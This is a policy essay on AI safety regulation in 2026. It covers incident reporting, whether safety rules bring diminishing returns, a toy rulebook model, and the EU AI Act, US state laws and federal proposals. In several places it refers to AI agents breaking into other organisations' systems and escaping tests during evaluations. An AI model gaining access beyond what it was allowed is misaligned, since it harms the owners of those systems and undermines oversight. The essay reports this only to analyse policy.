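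Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about incidents. California's lawsuit relies partly on what OpenAI told investigators, and another company's lawyers might conclude that it is safer to write less down. In medicine, Amalberti and colleagues report that after Florida amended its constitution to open hospitals' quality-assurance data to the public, hospitals reported fewer adverse events. But the public learned of the alleged gap between 27 incidents and more than 80 through the lawsuit, and a company shouldn't be able to hide a break-in by calling it a confidential safety report. A sensible policy would protect reports of near misses from punishment but require companies to tell anyone whose systems their models have entered.

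Reports also have to be shared quickly. In late July, Irregular told the four developers about its faulty test. The first developer to disclose its breaches did so on 30 July, but Google's became public only in mid-September. Irregular says it delayed its own account until its customers had commented. The delay was considerate to customers, but it left other testers to work out the problem from separate announcements. They could all have learned in July, through a confidential channel that named no developers, that the breaches had one cause.

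Even prompt reporting wouldn't be enough. AISI had published its warnings about internet access by October, and Tom's Hardware reports that Trajectory Labs later admitted it had lacked both Epoch's permission and adequate protections. AISI could only advise other evaluators, whereas aviation regulators who learn of a dangerous fault can order every airline to fix it before flying that aircraft again.

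## Whether AI safety rules already bring diminishing returns

Each time aviation regulators order airlines to fix a fault, they add to the rules airlines must follow. Amalberti and colleagues reported in 2005 that Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities were producing more than 200 new policies, guidance documents and rules a year and never removing old ones, although the accident rate had stayed at about 1 in a million for years. The article gives no source for the count, but Amalberti had worked at the Joint Aviation Authorities until 1999 and was well placed to know.

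### How rules pile up

In a very safe industry, an accident prompts a new rule, but accidents are so rare that nobody can tell whether the new rule helped or which old rules have stopped helping. An official who deletes a rule may get the blame for the next accident and will get little credit if nothing happens. Adding a rule is therefore safer for the official, even if everyone agrees that the rulebook is too long.

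Extra safeguards can also cause harm. Amalberti and colleagues say that pilots broke more of aviation's rules as those rules became harder to apply and legal pressure on pilots grew. Aircraft makers added software that stops pilots from flying too fast or too slowly, and it contributed to several near misses and accidents because crews misunderstood what it was doing.

Norway's railways required staff to set the parking brake on any train left standing for more than four hours. In March 2010, an operator at Oslo's Alnabru yard released the track brake by mistake, and a set of empty container wagons rolled down to the harbour. The parking brake would have held them. But according to the investigation that Elvik and Voll describe, staff at the yard didn't know about the rule and had never followed it. Until then, the yard had gone nearly forty years without a serious accident.

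The parking brake had also played a part in a 1993 accident. A driver set off without releasing it, noticed smoke after about 10 kilometres, and got out to release it. The locomotive rolled away and hit a local train, killing several people. A rule that depends on memory can fail when someone forgets to start or finish the procedure.

### Do very safe industries stop improving?

The claim that aviation safety had stopped improving is open to dispute. "About 1 in a million" is a round number, and a rate that fell from 1.4 to 0.7 in a million would still round to 1. Small improvements are also hard to see when accidents are rare. An industry that has 20 fatal accidents a year and reduces its risk by 3% annually would expect about 15 a year after ten years. But even with no change in risk, chance alone could make the yearly count vary between about 12 and 29. Those ten years of figures alone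 would probably not be enough to tell the improvement from luck.

Norway's railways, which have a longer record, were already fairly safe and still improved for decades. Elvik and Voll found that accidents of all kinds per million train kilometres fell by more than 80% between 1962 and 2011, and that most types became 3 to 5% less frequent each year. Fatal train accidents such as collisions and derailments fell from 14 in the first 15 years to 9 in the following 35. But collisions and derailments peaked around 1990 for unknown reasons, and trains seem to have begun hitting fixed objects more often, perhaps because wetter weather caused landslides.

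Elvik and Voll can't rule out that safety stopped improving at the end of the period they studied. Accidents were unusually rare from 2006 to 2009 and then increased, which could have been chance or the start of a new trend. They also didn't count safety rules, so their figures don't show how much of the improvement came from rules and how much from better equipment.

Returns on safety spending can diminish even while an industry keeps getting safer. If risk falls by 4% every year, it drops by about a third of its original level in the first decade and by less than 7% of that level in the fifth. If the safety budget stays the same, each unit of risk reduction costs about five times as much in the fifth decade as in the first.

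### A toy rulebook

A simple model shows when a rulebook becomes too long. Its numbers are invented. Each rule removes 20% of whatever risk remains, and adds a fixed burden worth 2% of the original risk. The burden includes money, and also the time that staff could have spent on other safety work. The gain from rule number n is:

gain = 20% × 0.8^(n − 1)

The first rule removes 20% of the original risk, the second 16% and the third 12.8%. The eleventh removes 2.1%, which is just enough to justify its burden. The twelfth removes 1.7%, so it and every later rule add more burden than benefit.

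The rulebook as a whole stays worthwhile for much longer, until about the fiftieth rule, when its total burden cancels out its total gain. An industry group can therefore be right that the newest rule is a waste even though the regulator is right that the rulebook saves lives.

The result changes if the rules overlap or miss the main risk.

| Situation | When further rules cost more than they gain | Original risk left at that point |
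|---|---|---|
| Every rule is new and well aimed | From the twelfth rule | 9% |
| A second regulator duplicates every rule | From the ninth pair | 17% |
| Each rule makes the others harder to follow, so the burden rises by 0.5 points with every rule | From the eighth rule | 21% |
| The rules address only 30% of the risk | From the sixth rule | 80% |

When the rulebook contains duplicates, the second rule gains nothing. A regulator who noticed this might conclude that returns had run out, even though the next new rule would gain 16%. The problem is worse in the last row, where returns have diminished by the sixth rule for the part of the risk that the rules cover, but four-fifths of the total risk remains. A single rule aimed at the neglected part would gain 14%.

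The number of worthwhile rules also depends on the size of the original risk, which people disagree about in AI. If the risk were ten times greater and each rule imposed the same burden, that burden would be 0.2% of the risk, and the first 21 rules would be worthwhile. So in this model, someone who thinks AI is ten times more dangerous than a colleague does should want about twice as many rules.

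### The AI rulebook in December 2026

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator the strongest powers. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that every provider of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks, such as chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control. These duties began in 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

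Companies can show they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, X has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta hasn't signed. Much of the Code concerns how a company organises itself. One commitment requires the company to say who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. The company must also give these people enough staff, money and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture.

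The Commission began using its powers within a month. In late August, its AI Office sent formal requests for information, some of them about safety, security and outside evaluations. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, if the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recorded and what they had changed as a result. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter whose signatories argue that the most demanding duties still rest on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify those claims.

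The EU postponed other parts of the Act through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Rules for "high-risk" uses such as employment and border management will apply from December 2027, and rules for safety components in regulated products from August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the delay gives standards bodies time to finish the technical standards companies will need. The delay didn't stop the Commission from enforcing the duties for general-purpose models in August.

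The main American rules come from the states. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar, and Illinois's SB 315 is another frontier safety law. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that lawmakers in New York and Illinois were considering bills combining published safety protocols with annual outside audits. California's SB 813, as introduced that year, went further towards outside control by having the state approve private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would have had some protection in court.

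Congress may replace some of these laws. In June, two House members released a draft bill that would require audits every six months by licensed private bodies and stop states from regulating AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of all three states. A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. One of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her Republican co-author hadn't agreed to the changes by the start of December.

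The federal government relies on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a light regulatory approach. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, assign an internal team to check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method.

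The companies have since agreed to have the internal team and the auditor in place by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company could meet both deadlines and still choose a lenient auditor.

Companies' own policies are the easiest to change. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to rely on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. That condition doesn't restrain companies that are closely matched, though Anthropic could argue that pausing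 alone would only let less careful companies take the lead.

In September, Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see problems that a short test before release would miss. But they can only report what they see unless the company also gives them the authority to delay a release.

The table classifies each measure by who mainly provides the safety. Measures that rely on the developer's experts resemble the ultra-adaptive model, those that rely on teams and disclosure resemble the high-reliability model, and those that rely on outside control resemble the ultra-safe model. These classifications are judgements.

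| Measure | Legal force | Mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding | Outside control, using evidence from developers |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary route to compliance | Teams and disclosure |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Teams and disclosure |
| California's SB 813, as introduced | Proposal | Outside control by private bodies |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Teams and disclosure |
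| Illinois's SB 315 | State law | Teams and disclosure, plus outside control where auditors have real powers |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Teams, with auditors the companies choose |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Company policy | The developer's experts, with some disclosure |
| Embedded evaluators | Company pledges | Teams, with outside observers |

There are early signs that AI safety rules are accumulating, at least in Europe. Between May and November 2026, EU bodies issued draft guidance on which systems count as high-risk, final guidance on transparency, a draft template for assessing effects on fundamental rights, and a report from a task force of companies that signed the Code. According to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the Code's general commitments get their detail in the task force's meetings. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility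 allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) then added a detailed checklist for one measure of one commitment. That is at least five documents in about six months, still far below a rate of 200 a year. Some of them probably save companies legal fees by answering questions they already had.

### What the rules have achieved and what they cost

The laws are too new for anyone to know whether they have reduced harm. The EU's enforcement powers are four months old, New York's law hasn't taken effect, and the first deadlines under the Accord are still ahead. SB 53 applied throughout 2026, and AI agents still broke into other organisations' systems that year, but it is unclear whether there would have been more break-ins without the law.

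Even if a law worked well, it might take years to tell. Suppose a law cuts serious incidents from an average of six a year to three. An industry that still averaged six would have three or fewer in about 15% of years by chance, so one year with three incidents would be weak evidence that the law worked. Better reporting could also raise the reported count while the real number fell.

Blood services could judge the effects of restricting donations much more easily than a regulator could judge the effects of AI safety rules. Health officials could weigh the tenfold fall in infection risk that Amalberti and colleagues report against the loss of donors, because infections, donations and transfusions can all be counted. An AI regulator would need to know how often agents caused harm, as well as how many ran, for how long and with what access.

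For now, the best available evidence is about what companies do. More than 30 providers still hadn't published summaries of their training data when the AI Office wrote to them in August, a year after the duty began. If they publish now, the Commission will have shown that enforcement changes behaviour, but not that it makes anyone safer. The duty to publish these summaries mainly serves copyright holders anyway.

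The cost figures are no better. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which assumes companies would adopt AI faster. So more than 90% of the estimate is a forecast about economic growth, and none of it measures what developers spend to comply with safety laws.

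The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. State AI laws also deal with matters such as deepfakes and chatbots, and few of them concern how a developer trains a frontier model. The count therefore reflects legislators' interest in AI more than the cost of making AI safer.

Costs probably matter most for small companies. At a debate in December, Matt Schruers, the trade group's head, argued that inconsistent state rules could drive smaller services out of some states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His example was laws that require a website to check users' ages but restrict the personal information it can collect to do so. Frontier laws mostly avoid this problem by exempting small developers. If compliance cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, a company at the June draft's limit of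 $500 million in revenue would spend 2% of its revenue on it, while one with $20 billion would spend 0.05%.

### Diminishing returns or something else?

People who complain that AI already has too many rules may be describing any of four problems, and each needs a different response.

| Problem | How to recognise it | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| True diminishing returns | Risk is already low, and even a well-aimed rule removes little of it | Possibly European aviation in 2005 | Stop adding rules and simplify |
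| Duplication | Two rules require the same work | Machinery with AI components, before the Omnibus | Let one rule or report satisfy both |
| Poor targeting | Companies comply, but the main cause of harm remains | Incident laws that miss escapes from tests | Rewrite the rule |
| Missing data | Nobody can say whether harm has changed | Most frontier AI rules | Collect figures before adding or removing rules |

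Frontier AI safety rules don't show diminishing returns. The incidents of 2026 repeated known mistakes, and basic precautions would have prevented several of them, so the next well-aimed rule could still do a lot of good. In the toy model, AI would be near the beginning of the series.

Some rules do duplicate each other, but that is easier to fix. Makers of machinery with AI components would have had to meet similar requirements under both the AI Act and the existing machinery safety rules. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Omnibus made compliance with the machinery rules sufficient, with an equivalent level of protection. Frontier developers may soon have to send similar incident reports to several states and the EU. A common form would save most of that work without weakening any of the laws. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that states harmonise their rules for this reason.

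Poor targeting is the more serious problem. SB 53's reporting duty probably doesn't cover most of the 2026 incidents, because they hurt nobody physically. The Accord includes a specific request that companies stop their models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. This voluntary agreement therefore addresses the year's main failure more directly than California's binding law. Adding more duties like those in SB 53 would bring small returns, but only because they wouldn't cover the same failures either.

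Governments and companies also sometimes drop or delay AI rules before anyone has tried them, a problem that aviation's rules didn't have. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with one based mainly on notices to the public. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the group's complaint that the new version removes many important safety and testing requirements. Colorado therefore learned little about whether the original law, which may have been badly designed, would have worked. Anthropic also withdrew its pledge to pause, but it did so because of competition, which isn't evidence that pausing would have been useless.

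### How to remove a rule safely

The audits in the House's June draft would end after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). With an audit every six months, Congress would have up to six rounds of results from each developer before deciding whether to renew. That should be enough to learn whether auditors find real problems, if someone compares the results. But a divided Congress could let useful audits lapse without making a decision.

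The draft's freeze on state laws would end on the same schedule. Keith reports that at the December debate, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, criticised the proposed Frontier AI Act's three-year override of state laws, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". His point applies to any fixed period, so a rule's expiry date should depend on how quickly its subject changes.

Expiry dates have had mixed results. Congress has repeatedly extended the ban on most passenger-safety rules for private spaceflight, although companies had made slow progress on voluntary standards. The EU postponed its deadlines for high-risk AI because the standards weren't ready. In both cases, legislators had to make a decision by a set date but still lacked the knowledge to make a good one.

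Scheduled reviews have the same weakness, as France's repeated revisions of its hospital fire rules showed. A review works better when someone has checked the rule against evidence, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its recommendation of a coding test after five months. But changing a company's advice is much easier than changing a law.

Reviewers need the power to replace a measure as well as adjust it. The FRONTIER Act would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing, Congress could lower that threshold. But if a model's danger comes to depend mostly on the tools it uses, no threshold based on training operations will identify the right companies. Bommasani and colleagues recommend allowing for both kinds of change from the start, because early choices are hard to reverse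 once companies and regulators have built on them.

Governments can remove rules successfully. In 2017, the FAA replaced many detailed design rules for small aircraft and kept its power to refuse a certificate. Norway's railways also dropped a check, with less certain results. The driver and the conductor both check the signal before a passenger train departs, but freight trains have long left with only the driver checking. Elvik and Voll say the railway may have done this to cut costs, and may also have come to rely on later safeguards, such as automatic braking. Those safeguards may have made the second check unnecessary, or the railway may have given up part of its safety margin to save a salary. Neither case shows how removing the rules affected the accident rate.

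Staff at Alnabru, where the wagons ran away, didn't understand why the parking brake rule existed, and somebody tidying the rulebook could easily have deleted it as obsolete. When a regulator writes a rule, it should therefore record which harm the rule is meant to prevent and which figures should change if it works. For a rule about agents' internet access, one such figure could be the number of unauthorised connections per 1,000 test runs. If a newer control prevents the same connections, the regulator can remove the old rule with some confidence.

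Regulators can't judge rules against very rare disasters by their results. If a rule is meant to protect model weights from theft, years may pass without a theft whether or not the rule works. The regulator has to test the protection directly, for example by hiring experts to attempt a theft with and without the control in place. If the control makes no difference to their success, it is a reasonable candidate for removal, but the regulator should still require developers to protect the weights.
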